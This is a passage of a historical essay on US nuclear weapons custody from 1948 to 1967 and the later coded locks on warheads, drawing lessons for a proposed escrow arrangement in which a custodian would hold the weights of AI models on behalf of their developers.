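The two sides put their cases to Truman on 21 July 1948, and both Forrestal and Lilienthal recorded the meeting in their diaries. Forrestal's short entry, *Meeting at the White House* (National Security Archive, 1948), gives familiarity and unified command as the military's chief reasons for wanting custody. Lilienthal's notes (National Security Archive, 1948) are much longer and more colourful. He began dictating them as soon as he returned to his office, so his memory was fresh, but he plainly enjoyed his opponents' difficulties.

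By Lilienthal's account, the meeting lasted from 4:00 to 4:15 p.m. All five commissioners came, and Forrestal brought Carpenter, Royall and Stuart Symington, the secretary of the air force. Carpenter read a long letter aloud until Truman, growing impatient, told him, "I can read." Lilienthal therefore did not read his own letter. He said the real question was one of policy, to which Truman had given more thought than any other living man, and that Truman did not need his advice on it. Lilienthal then read out the delivery clause and said that if Truman ever judged a transfer necessary, the AEC could carry it out effectively.

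Symington compared the bomb to a product that a manufacturer improves after its salesmen hear customers' complaints. He also mentioned a Los Alamos scientist who, he thought, did not want the country to use the bomb at all. Truman replied that he did not want to use it either unless he absolutely had to. He said, in the passage that Wellerstein quotes in full, that "this isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people, and that the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Forrestal again raised the need for familiarity with the bomb, appealing to Truman as an old weaponeer. Royall complained that 98% of the money for atomic energy was spent on weapons, which made no sense if the country was not going to use them.

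Forrestal recorded none of these exchanges, but he did note Truman's remark that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it. That remark best explains the outcome. Both men wrote that Truman put off his decision.

The meeting probably changed little. Hewlett and Duncan report that Clark Clifford, one of Truman's closest advisers, had told Lilienthal three weeks earlier that the president was determined to keep custody civilian. Truman told his cabinet on 23 July that he had decided against the transfer but might reconsider after the autumn elections. The next day he announced that custody of atomic weapons was among "the proper functions of the civil authorities". He based this on the principle that a free society puts civil authority above military power (Truman Library, 1948). Forrestal, who had not received an advance copy of the statement, was annoyed to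 learn that Truman had overruled him in public.

Truman's formal letter reached Forrestal on 6 August and gave four reasons: public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements, and the general world situation. Truman had therefore accepted Bradbury's technical argument as well as Lilienthal's political one. The crisis in Berlin made the services want the bombs close at hand in case of war, but Truman had told the meeting that this was no time "to be juggling an atom bomb around".

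### Who ran the storage sites

Truman's decision left the bombs in civilian custody, but the military did most of the work of looking after them. According to the Department of Defense, around 1950 the AEC had eleven people at Site Baker, one of the permanent storage sites, and the services had about 500. The military staff included two bomb assembly teams of 77 men each, 140 to 150 other technical and administrative workers, and about 200 guards. They inspected, maintained and modified the weapons, including the nuclear parts, for the AEC. An agreement of May 1949 had divided up the duties. The other storage sites worked in a similar way.

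The AEC had neither enough staff nor a plan to run the sites without the services. By the committee's 1948 definition, the AEC had kept formal accountability and supervision but handed over most of the daily work of protection, inspection and repair.

The Defense Department had an interest in showing how much the AEC depended on it, but the AEC's own historians, Hewlett and Duncan, describe much the same situation in 1947. An army colonel at Sandia was personally responsible for the weapon materials there and took orders about them from the AEC's general manager, while his military superior reported to Groves. Hewlett and Duncan call this "at least a semblance" of AEC custody. Groves argued at the time that the AEC's manager could not really be responsible for the stockpile unless he commanded the troops who guarded it.

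A custodian of model weights could easily end up in the same position. If it lacked engineers and hired the developer's staff to run the machines, the people it was supposed to restrain would have daily access to the weights. The arrangement at Site Baker also weakened the AEC's position over time, because by 1950 the services had about 1,500 trained people and had shown that they could do the work. The AEC had therefore lost its technical argument before Truman approved lasting transfers of bomb components that June.

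### Why custody mattered if only the president could order use

Custody of the bombs and authority to order their use were separate questions. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the act regulates who holds the weapons but does not mention who may use them. This separation might suggest that Truman could safely have given the services the bombs and forbidden them to drop any without his order.

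In July 1948, however, no formal policy reserved the order to use atomic bombs to the president. Truman had told the military to use no more of them the day after the bombing of Nagasaki in 1945, but nobody had since written down who would decide in a future war. In May 1948, Royall asked the National Security Council to settle the question and suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, might authorise use themselves. The council's paper NSC-30, which Truman tacitly approved that September, was the first official document to give the decision to the president alone. Until then, the AEC's custody had much the same effect as a written rule, because the services could not use bombs they did not hold, whatever they believed about their authority.

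Custody remained useful after September because a commander might disobey an order or misunderstand it in a crisis. If he had bombs on his own base, he might have used one after a false report of an attack. With the AEC as custodian, the president first had to order a delivery. He made that decision separately, before any decision about use, and civilian officials outside the chain of command would know about the delivery.

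Eleven AEC employees could not have stopped 500 soldiers from seizing the bombs at Site Baker, so civilian custody was a better safeguard against haste and misunderstanding than against a determined mutiny. But officers who wanted to use a bomb without permission would first have had to take it from its lawful custodian, and they would have needed subordinates willing to help.

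## How custody of the bomb passed to the military, 1950 to 1967

American nuclear weapons passed from the AEC to the armed services in small steps between 1950 and 1967, without any single decision or announced change of policy (Wellerstein 2012, *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*). When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the country had about 1,000 nuclear weapons, and the AEC held all but a few dozen. When he left office eight years later, the country had about 18,000, and the services held 90% of them. Presidents transferred the weapons under a power to order deliveries that Congress had written into the 1946 act and kept, in almost the same words, in its 1954 revision.

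### From empty casings to complete bombs, 1950 to 1953

The transfer began with parts that could not cause a nuclear explosion. American bombs of the time came in two pieces, a large non-nuclear assembly containing the high explosives and electronics, and a smaller capsule of fissile material that had to be inserted before the bomb would work. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department, call this design the key to how the custody dispute ended, because it let presidents decide custody of each part separately.

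In March 1950 the AEC itself proposed giving the services custody of the non-nuclear parts, which soldiers were already inspecting and maintaining. David Lilienthal, who had led the opposition to military custody, had left the AEC the month before. On 14 June, Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 assemblies of the Mark 4 bomb for training. According to the Department of Defense, the services argued that their teams had to work on real bombs for several days without a break to prove they could assemble them as fast as the war plans required.

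North Korea invaded South Korea eleven days later, and the services asked to store non-nuclear assemblies near their bombers overseas. Only the capsules would then have to cross the ocean in an emergency, which would save scarce transport aircraft and allow the first attacks to start sooner. Truman agreed, and by the end of July the services had 89 assemblies in Britain. They soon had others on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. In January 1952 Truman added American bases in French Morocco, and officials planned not to tell the French.

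Truman first gave the military complete bombs on 6 April 1951. Exactly two years earlier, he had told the AEC's scientific advisers that he had decided the custody question and that it would stay decided while he had any say in it. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, somehow found out that the Joint Chiefs had asked for a small number of complete weapons, and telephoned the White House. Truman invited him over that afternoon but had already decided to approve the request. He assigned nine bombs to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, who was to hold them as the president's personal representative. Dean left with the impression that Truman would consult the AEC and the State Department before using any. The air force took the bombs to Guam in late June.

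By then the AEC was putting up little resistance. Wainstein and colleagues report that in March its chairman had called AEC custody an empty concept because the services already did so much of the work. In April the AEC and the Military Liaison Committee jointly proposed giving the services enough capsules to match their assemblies overseas. The Joint Chiefs rejected this as "untimely" without explanation.

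The Chiefs reopened the matter that December, complaining that divided responsibility for the stockpile harmed the country. Their complaint led to rules that Truman approved on 10 September 1952. The president would authorise the secretary of defense to use atomic weapons, under conditions the president chose. The Defense Department would have custody of all weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as the department needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness". The AEC would keep the rest, though the services would guard every storage site.

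The military received few weapons under these rules at first, but the rules made later transfers much easier to justify. The services no longer had to persuade the president to make an exception to civilian custody. They only had to show that readiness required more weapons, and they were the experts on readiness. The Defense Department soon drafted a plan to take over the entire stockpile, but the secretary of defense dropped it after consulting the State Department and the AEC.

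On 20 June 1953, Eisenhower let the services hold capsules for their assemblies in places where the United States could decide alone, which in practice meant Guam and the carriers. Each site could have no more capsules than assemblies, and the services had to be able to inspect and maintain the capsules there. In 1954 his administration also approved complete weapons for bases in Britain, Morocco and West Germany.

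That December, Eisenhower approved a plan to spread weapons among operating bases at home as well. His letter said he would decide from time to time, in separate actions, how many weapons to transfer. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson told the Joint Chiefs that only additional transfers for later schedules would need the president's approval. The Department of Defense's history says the two texts seem to differ in meaning and reports no evidence that anyone argued about it.

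### Civilian custodians on military bases, 1955 to 1957

In August 1955 Eisenhower set a new threshold of 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The AEC would keep custody of weapons above it, even when they were stored on air bases or aboard ships. At each base, the AEC stationed a small detachment of custodians who controlled the buildings that held the capsules. Nobody could insert a capsule into one of these weapons unless a custodian approved and was present. In an emergency, a senior commander could have the weapon loaded into a bomber without its capsule.

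No one had tried keeping civilians beside weapons that were almost ready for use before, and the services disliked the arrangement from the start. In April 1956, Wilson explained their objections to Lewis Strauss, who now chaired the AEC. Crews had to install the capsule before they loaded the weapon. If a commander expecting an attack loaded early, his crews would have to unload every weapon to install the capsules once the president released them. If he sent the bombers away to protect them, they would carry incomplete weapons and have to land before they could strike. Wilson also worried that even a well-disguised civilian aboard a ship could reveal to a spy what the ship was carrying.

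The AEC agreed in June 1956 to withdraw its civilians from ships and from vehicles and aircraft carrying weapons. In February 1957, at Eisenhower's direction, military officers took over as the AEC's custodians at all the other sites too. The AEC usually appointed the commanding officer of the base or ship. The AEC formally kept custody of the country's most powerful weapons, but its representative was the officer who would carry out an order to use them.

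Another problem was how quickly the services could get the AEC's remaining stock in a war. In 1953 the AEC estimated that a presidential order would reach the storage plants in twelve minutes. Roger Kyes, the deputy secretary of defense, replied that this estimate assumed ideal conditions and ignored the difficulty of notifying many people in scattered places during an emergency. A practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays.

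Eisenhower approved a new procedure on 4 April 1956. If the head of continental air defence or one of several other senior commanders declared a defence emergency, the Atomic Energy Commission's custodians would receive notice through military channels and automatically hand over every finished weapon in their custody to the services, without waiting for the president. Eisenhower also gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain situations, including the air defence of the United States.

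### The last transfers, 1959 to 1967

In February 1959 Eisenhower ordered the AEC to transfer to the military all dispersed weapons, those stored with or near the forces that would use them, whatever their explosive power. The AEC had agreed and had informed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress supervised it. This left the AEC with custody only of a reserve at the main storage sites. In March 1960 a revised agreement ended the automatic transfer of this reserve in an emergency. Even after a commander declared one, the weapons would be transferred only if the Joint Chiefs or someone above them gave the order.

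The reserve shrank to 1,800 weapons by the mid-1960s, about 6% of the stockpile. The AEC stored them at eight military sites, where it employed 36 people at a cost of $293,000 a year. In July 1966 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed transferring the weapons to the Defense Department because AEC custody no longer served a practical purpose. The AEC and the Defense Department spent part of the winter arguing over whether the letter to President Lyndon Johnson should summarise the AEC's other responsibilities. The Defense Department feared that a summary would turn the AEC's interpretation of them into dogma. Johnson approved the transfer in February 1967. The AEC continued to make weapons and check their quality.

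Wainstein and colleagues give the number of weapons in civilian and military custody up to 1959. From 1951 on, their figures add up to the yearly totals in the Department of Defense's history, which are as of 30 June, the end of the fiscal year.

| Year | AEC | Armed services | Services' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
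| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The sources disagree on some points. The figure of nine weapons in 1953 is well below Wellerstein's few dozen. For 1959, the Department of Defense says that Eisenhower's order gave the services about 82% of the stockpile, but the table gives 68%, perhaps because many of the weapons had not yet changed hands by the end of June. According to the official history, agencies also counted in different ways, particularly before 1961.

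The AEC held more than three times as many weapons in 1959 as in 1953, even though its share of the stockpile had fallen sharply. The stockpile grew by about 11,100 weapons in those six years, and three quarters of the growth was in the services' holdings. Custody shifted mainly because the services received most of the new weapons, while the AEC's own stock fell in only one year.

### Why presidents gave up civilian custody

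Wellerstein offers three intertwined explanations: a more dangerous world, an AEC that fought less hard, and changes in the weapons themselves.

The danger increased when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and the Korean War began within a year. But the AEC offered the non-nuclear parts, and Truman transferred the 90 training assemblies, before the war began. In three years of fighting, the services' stock of complete bombs rose from none to nine. The large transfers started with Eisenhower's order of June 1953, a month before the armistice.

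Fear of a surprise attack fits the timing better. By 1953 the Soviet Union had a stockpile and aircraft to deliver it. When Kyes asked for full military custody that year, he used much the same arguments as Forrestal had in 1948, but the danger was no longer hypothetical. In 1955 the Joint Chiefs reported that commanders planned to use most of their weapons in the first few days of a war. The air force also began keeping more and more of its bombers ready to take off at 15 minutes' notice. The AEC kept custody of the reserve weapons longest, which supports this explanation because the services would need those last.

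The AEC's loss of resolve is most visible in 1950 and 1951, when it twice proposed giving up custody of parts of the bomb before it had to. It later recovered some of that resolve. In 1956 Wilson wanted to end AEC custody of the largest weapons on military bases but did not press the point because he understood that the AEC felt strongly about it.

The AEC could only delay a transfer that the president wanted. Lilienthal won in 1948 because Truman already agreed with him. Truman also had reasons to distrust the services, which were fighting each other over money and missions. In May 1948 his budget director, James Webb, watched Truman reprimand the Joint Chiefs for ignoring instructions. Webb told Lilienthal that it would be terrible to hand atomic bombs to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services". Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, had spent most of his life in the army.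 The change of president probably mattered more than any change of commissioners, although Truman had made the first transfers.

The effect of weapon design is harder to separate from the other causes of the transfer. In the later "sealed-pit" weapons, engineers built the fissile core permanently into the weapon, so there was no separate capsule for a crew to insert before use or for a civilian custodian to withhold. Missiles made civilian custody harder still, because a warhead had to sit on top of its missile to be ready for launch. By 1967 the Department of Defense could argue that AEC custody of the warheads in missile silos and submarines would seriously weaken the country's defences.

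The bombs that Truman released had removable capsules, so sealed weapons cannot explain how the transfer began. The high-yield weapons whose civilian custodians the services found inconvenient in 1956 also had removable capsules. Wellerstein adds that the designs were a choice. If the government had cared most about civilian custody, it could have asked for weapons that made separate custody practical. It did not, which is partly a sign that attitudes had already changed.

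One later practice supports Wellerstein. For some sealed weapons, custodians withheld an arming plug without which the warhead could not explode. Engineers could evidently still give a custodian an essential part to hold, though this made the response slower.

The political scientist Peter Feaver sees custody as part of a wider dilemma, which he explained to a Senate committee in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when the president orders their use and never to go off otherwise, but measures that help with one aim can make the other harder to achieve. The right balance depends on the international situation and on technology, so no government can settle it for good. Civilian custody clearly served the "never" side. Feaver's reasoning suggests that presidents would loosen it as they grew more afraid that a surprise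 attack would leave them unable to respond.

Feaver's history of the custody dispute, *Guarding the guardians* (1992), distinguishes "assertive" from "delegative" control. Roughly, control is assertive when civilians restrict what the armed forces can do with nuclear weapons, and delegative when they let commanders hold usable weapons and trust them to follow orders. Feaver describes a breach in assertive control from 1950 to 1952, delegative control from 1953 to 1958, and a resurgence of assertive control from 1959 to 1962. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), the literature now uses the same distinction to classify the command systems of other nuclear states.

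The resurgence of civilian control began in the same year that the AEC gave up most of its remaining weapons, so civilian control and civilian custody are different things. The government tightened control while leaving the weapons with the services, for instance by ending automatic transfers in 1960. The coded locks that followed put a barrier inside the weapon.

Feaver also describes a "paradox of control," in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find ways around them. The appointment of commanding officers as AEC custodians is a mild example. Both agencies approved it, but it kept a rule formally in force after the rule had stopped restraining anyone.

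### What the country lost

The transfer was legal and left the president's authority over use intact. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* notes that only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons today. Truman's main concern in 1948 was to keep any officer from making that decision himself. If that was the purpose of AEC custody, the government could reasonably say it had found other ways to achieve it.

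Some members of Congress thought the change had gone too far. In February 1960 Representative Chet Holifield, a member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, complained of an "erosion of civilian control". He blamed a gradual surrender to military pressure and the growing number and variety of weapons. He accepted that technology had made the old procedures obsolete, but he objected to handling the problem by "subterfuge" and wanted Congress and the public to debate it openly. His immediate concern was the arrangements for weapons in allied countries, but his complaint applies to the whole transfer, which went ahead through classified letters and interagency agreements.

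The most important loss was the requirement that the president make a separate decision to hand over a bomb to the military before any decision to use it. By 1959 commanders held most of the weapons, and the need for a presidential order had become a rule that officers were expected to obey, with much less physical restraint to enforce it. Between 1956 and 1960 a senior commander could even trigger the transfer of the weapons the AEC still held.

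Civilian officials also lost the advance notice and the chance to object that a delivery order would have given them. In 1951, Dean expected to be consulted, but once officials no longer held the weapons, consultation would have depended on the president's goodwill.

It is hard to say how much difference this made. No American officer used a nuclear weapon without authority in these years, although Feaver told the Senate that the country had had far too many close calls with accidents. Wellerstein is unimpressed by the AEC's record as a restraint, since it did not keep the stockpile to a reasonable size and could not have guaranteed that the services would never misuse the weapons. But he thinks that civilians brought a different attitude to the bomb, and that Truman and Lilienthal were right to distrust the military's early enthusiasm for it. This seems fair. Civilian custody was most useful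 before September 1948, when there was not yet a formal policy that only the president could order the bomb's use, and when delay did little harm because the Soviet Union had no bomb. By the late 1950s the government had clearer rules about use, and keeping civilians beside thousands of weapons on alert would have been expensive and slow.

### How warheads differ from model weights

Truman could limit the risk of military custody by handing over only a few bombs. The nine sent to Guam in 1951 were about 2% of the stockpile. A custodian of model weights cannot limit the risk in the same way, because a single complete copy gives its holder the whole model.

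Officials could also count bombs, so Eisenhower could enforce his condition that capsules not outnumber assemblies. Even so, the official figures for 1959 are hard to reconcile. An inventory of model weights would not reveal an extra copy of the file.

A president who regretted a transfer could order the bombs back, and the services already returned weapons regularly to the AEC for modernisation and received replacements. The AEC could experiment with military custody for a decade and tighten the terms again in 1960, but a custodian that releases readable weights on bad terms cannot get the copies back.

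The pressure on a custodian of weights to give them back would also start sooner. Nuclear weapons spend almost all their time in storage, so the AEC could lock them away without interrupting anyone's ordinary work. The services had to base their case for custody on exercises, war plans and the fear of an attack. A laboratory needs its weights all day, so after the custodian's first failure it could point to customers who had lost service, which would be a good argument for getting its own copy back.

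A decryption key resembles the capsule because a custodian can leave the encrypted weights, or the rest of the bomb, with the user and withhold only the small part needed to make them work. Capsules had to be flown to the bombers, and slow delivery did more than anything else to discredit separate custody. A key server can respond in less than a second when the connection works, so a laboratory would have a weaker complaint about delay than the air force had.

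A nuclear capsule was easier to control after delivery than a decryption key is. A custodian could remove the capsule from an unused bomb and take it away, but withdrawing a key does not secure weights that a machine has already decrypted. The military services also could not make spare capsules, whereas anyone who obtains a key can copy it.

Wellerstein's observation about weapon design also applies to AI products. A robot, a vehicle or a computer on an isolated military network may be unable to contact a key server, so its maker may store readable weights inside it. If developers build many such products, they will be able to tell a future custodian that separate custody is technically impossible. The difficulty would be real by then, but it would result from the developers' own earlier decisions. A government that wanted to keep escrow possible would have to raise the matter while engineers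 were still designing the systems.

Any escrow agreement would also need an emergency clause, and the 1956 procedure is a poor model for one because some of the commanders who could declare the emergency would also have received the weapons. An agreement that let a laboratory recover its weights by declaring an emergency itself would repeat this mistake.

The 1960 revision was much better. The order to transfer the weapons had to come from a higher level and include a secret code word that the AEC and the Defense Department chose together. The AEC gave the word to its custodians, and the Defense Department gave it to the Joint Chiefs. Each custodian could therefore check that an order was genuine without relying on the local commander. An escrow agreement could use a digital signature for the same purpose and require someone independent of the laboratory to declare the emergency.

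The AEC depended on the services at the operating bases, as it had at Site Baker. Its custodians relied on the services for buildings, transport and most of their communications, even before military officers replaced them. A custodian of weights would have the kind of custody that the AEC had in 1957 if it depended on a laboratory in this way and then saved money by appointing the laboratory's own head of security as its representative.

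## American warheads on allied bases and the move from guards to coded locks

Presidents could transfer atomic weapons to the American armed services but not to allies, because Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibited foreign governments from possessing them. NATO nevertheless decided in December 1957 to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe for allied aircraft and missiles to deliver in a war. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles promised that the warheads would stay in American custody until fighting began. At first, keeping this promise depended mostly on small detachments of American guards.

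### What counted as custody

The act prohibited possession and never mentioned custody, so the military wrote its own definition. Under that definition, the United States had custody of a weapon if taking it without authorisation would require "an act of force". According to the Department of Defense's history, nobody specified how much force, so a single sentry could arguably satisfy the definition. The host country was responsible for protecting the weapons against saboteurs and enemy troops.

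American control was weakest over the weapons that had to be ready soonest. Honest John rockets were slow to prepare, and their warheads were normally kept in storage. If an American commander ordered a warhead fitted during a crisis, the American custodian kept a part it needed to explode. Some Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missiles had to stand ready on their launchers, but the custodians still kept the arming plug and controlled the firing console. For the longer-range Thor and Jupiter missiles, the Pentagon decided that putting back a withheld part would take too long. Launching one took two keys, and an allied officer held one of them, so American custody, according to the history, depended on the other key alone.

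Aircraft were the most disputed case. In January 1960 General Lauris Norstad, who commanded both NATO's forces and the American forces in Europe, decided to put allied strike squadrons on Quick Reaction Alert. Two aircraft in each squadron would be ready to take off within 15 minutes, with complete nuclear bombs attached. Congress's Joint Committee learned of the procedure only when it took effect in July. Two years earlier, the Pentagon had assured the committee that it would keep the nuclear parts of weapons separate from the aircraft and missiles that carried them.

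Officials and legislators disagreed about whether the United States still possessed a bomb once it was loaded on an allied aircraft. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, thought this created joint custody, which Congress would have to authorise. Representative Chet Holifield was willing to accept that the bomb was in American custody while the aircraft was on the ground, but not "after the wheels are up". The State and Defense departments replied that the president had constitutional authority to let armed allied aircraft take off when an attack was imminent.

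The State Department defended the custody arrangements for American warheads on allied bases without having seen them. According to a department memorandum of February 1961, its diplomats had negotiated the stockpile agreements without asking how the military would guard the weapons. The United States had also assured the Soviet Union that it kept exclusive custody. In the summer of 1960 the department sent an official to inspect typical sites, but he got only as far as Paris because Norstad objected. The Pentagon did not send the department the technical agreements until 30 January 1961. The memorandum warned that without regular visits by civilians, military pressure for readiness would weaken any rules the government adopted.

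### What the committee found in Europe

In November and December 1960, Holifield led a subcommittee to 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. The subcommittee reported "serious doubt" whether the alert procedures complied with section 92. It also accused the State and Defense departments of failing to follow the intent of the law, because they had made secret arrangements with allies that Congress never reviewed.

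Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, provided the clearest count of the guards in a briefing he helped give two months later. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records his description of one site. Two armed F-84F fighter-bombers stood inside a fence, ready to take off within five minutes. One American serviceman was inside the fence, and four guards, whose nationality a censor deleted from the memorandum, stood outside. An American officer waited by a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Wiesner said the pilots could plainly take off with the bombs if they wanted to. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon official at the same briefing, mentioned that a congressman had found a missile's American launch key hanging on a control-room wall.

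The lone serviceman could have challenged an intruder, raised the alarm and perhaps stopped one disturbed pilot, but he had little chance against a squadron acting together. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who advised the committee, reportedly asked a young sentry at a German airfield what he would do if a pilot tried to leave without permission. When the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

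Holifield later told a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that the United States had technical custody but "very little real custody". He feared that an allied government might be unstable or infiltrated by communists, or that officers might seize the weapons in what he called a "Colonel's Revolt". More guards would not have solved this problem unless they outnumbered the allied troops at the airfield.

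### A lock inside the weapon

Agnew suggested an electronic lock that would leave the bomb on the aircraft but keep the means of arming it under American control. The subcommittee recommended fitting such locks to all nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. The lock, known as a permissive action link, prevents the warhead from arming until someone enters the correct code, according to War on the Rocks. It was first called a "prescribed action link", but officials changed the name to make it sound less restrictive to the armed forces.

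An early version of the lock gave two American custodians two digits each of a four-digit code. Unlike one of Shamir's shares, half the code was useful on its own, because it left only 100 possibilities instead of 10,000. Later locks disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

In a memorandum of May 1962, attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Wiesner explained that any level of command could hold the lock's code, including the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer held it, the weapon would be as ready as before and an ally would still be unable to use it without his help, but the lock would not restrain the officer himself. Keeping the code at a higher headquarters would restrain him too, but using the weapon would then depend on a message getting through.

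Officials also considered giving the allies part of the control. At the February 1961 briefing, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter proposed that the host country have its own code, so that firing a weapon would require two governments. Another participant learned that designers could require separate signals from NATO's commander, the United States and the host. A host-country code would have given each host a technical veto, but Kennedy's eventual order did not include one.

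Wiesner listed four purposes for a lock, in order of increasing difficulty:

1. stopping a single psychotic person;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
4. making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it by force.

He thought the available locks would probably stop an individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. They could not fully achieve the fourth purpose, because a foreign power might have time to find a way around the lock. He recommended research on mechanisms that would make the weapon destroy itself if anyone tried.

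*The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (OpEdNews, 2020) quotes an official named Pender, who doubted that locks would end the dispute with the committee. A lock could not stop an ally from seizing a bomb, although it would probably remove the main reason to seize one. His point was legally sound. If section 92 prohibited foreign possession, an allied pilot who flew away with a locked bomb would still possess it. Holifield wanted Congress to change the law openly if the old idea of possession had become obsolete.

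### Why the military objected

The Joint Chiefs of Staff at first saw no need for locks because they considered the existing custody arrangements satisfactory. By September 1962 their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, accepted that locks could be useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but he still worried about locking weapons that only Americans handled. If a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters holding the codes, or communications failed, American troops might be unable to use their weapons. He told the committee that the United States could "be disarmed in effect" by a device it had introduced too quickly.

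Communications in Europe were poor enough to make this plausible. Holifield said that one base the subcommittee visited relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. The committee itself opposed locks on weapons aboard American ships, because it saw a risk of delay and there were no allies aboard to guard against.

Wiesner answered that an order to fire has to reach the troops anyway, so the code can travel with it. This works if the president is alive and able to communicate. It does not help in the case Lemnitzer described, but troops in that case would be firing without a current order, which is one of the things the lock was supposed to prevent. A lock would also weaken the advance authority Eisenhower had given some commanders, unless they had the codes, so part of the disagreement was about how much discretion those commanders should keep.

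### Kennedy's decision and the slow installation

Wiesner gave Kennedy five options for a crash programme. Each included the weapons in the one before.

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
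| 3 | The British-based systems as well | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| 4 | Weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except those for American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| 5 | The remaining American weapons in Britain and those for carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the fifth option. The first would have covered the weapons that most alarmed the committee at about an eighth of the cost, but the fifth also put locks on weapons that no ally would handle, so the programme restrained American officers as well as allies.

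That April Kennedy had authorised more warheads for allied forces in Europe before the locks were ready, and in the same document he ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to develop the locks as soon as practicable. Locks later made it easier to justify spreading weapons among more bases in a crisis, because control depended less on the guards at each base.

Installing the locks took much longer than Wiesner expected. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had none, and the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) put the programme in the top category for national resources. Yet in 1974, during an armed dispute between two NATO members, apparently Greece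 and Turkey, the secretary of defense learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still lacked locks. Installing them took about two more years. In 1981, around half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended as a stopgap for some weapons. The navy generally did not use permissive action links at sea.

### The code for the Minuteman missiles

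Minuteman missiles stood in silos in the United States, so locks on them could restrain only Americans. The Pentagon was slower to decide on these locks. According to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), it put off the decision that August until it had a feasibility report. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, later said he had personally made sure the missiles got locks.

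Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, told McNamara that the locks had been useless. By his account, quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, the air force's Strategic Air Command had quietly set the code to zeros, and everyone knew it. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" and asked who had authorised it.

The air force denied the story in a paper for Congress, which said that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied with evidence from the air force's own documents. A 1973 manual gave eight zeros as the setting of the code switches "under normal conditions". The launch checklist included turning the switch that unlocked the missiles, but had no step for entering a different code first. The air force installed new panels in 1977, and the 1978 manual was the first to include a step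 for entering an unlock code.

The air force could argue from the words "under normal conditions" that the zeros were only a resting position. The 1978 manual also gave a normal setting, which crews had to replace before a launch. But the 1973 checklist did not tell them to replace anything, so Blair's reading is more natural. His strongest evidence is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which says that the new equipment required "removing the launch enable code" from the launch centres. Even if the code was not eight zeros, the crews already had it, so the lock could not stop a crew that decided to launch without an order.

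Strategic Air Command made the change because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts and letting one crew member sleep on duty. The main safeguard had been a rule that two people must watch each other, though Blair writes that crews had long broken it by sleeping anyway. To relax the rule officially, the command needed a lock that worked. The unlock code would now arrive with the launch order. Today the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

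McNamara mistakenly assumed that installing the lock was enough. The people who managed the code cared most about being able to launch quickly, and they could defeat the lock's purpose without damaging it or breaking into anything. An escrow custodian could do the same by leaving a decryption key permanently available to a laboratory to avoid complaints about outages. Inspecting the equipment might not reveal this. A better test would be to ask the laboratory to try starting the model without the custodian's permission.

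### Would a coded lock work for weights?

Coded locks let the United States control its bombs in Europe by keeping the code rather than the bomb itself. Allied forces could have a bomb on their aircraft, and even fly it away, without gaining control of it. Encryption allows the same arrangement for model weights, since one party can store the encrypted weights while another keeps the key.

The separation is useful only if the lock is hard to get around. Encryption protects a stored file better than the early locks protected weapons, because there is no mechanism to bypass and a 256-bit key has more than 10⁷⁷ possible values, compared with 10,000 for a four-digit code. The key has to be strong because a thief can copy the file and keep guessing indefinitely, whereas a bomb can disable itself after several wrong guesses. Encryption stops protecting the weights once the model runs, because the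 machine then needs them in readable form.

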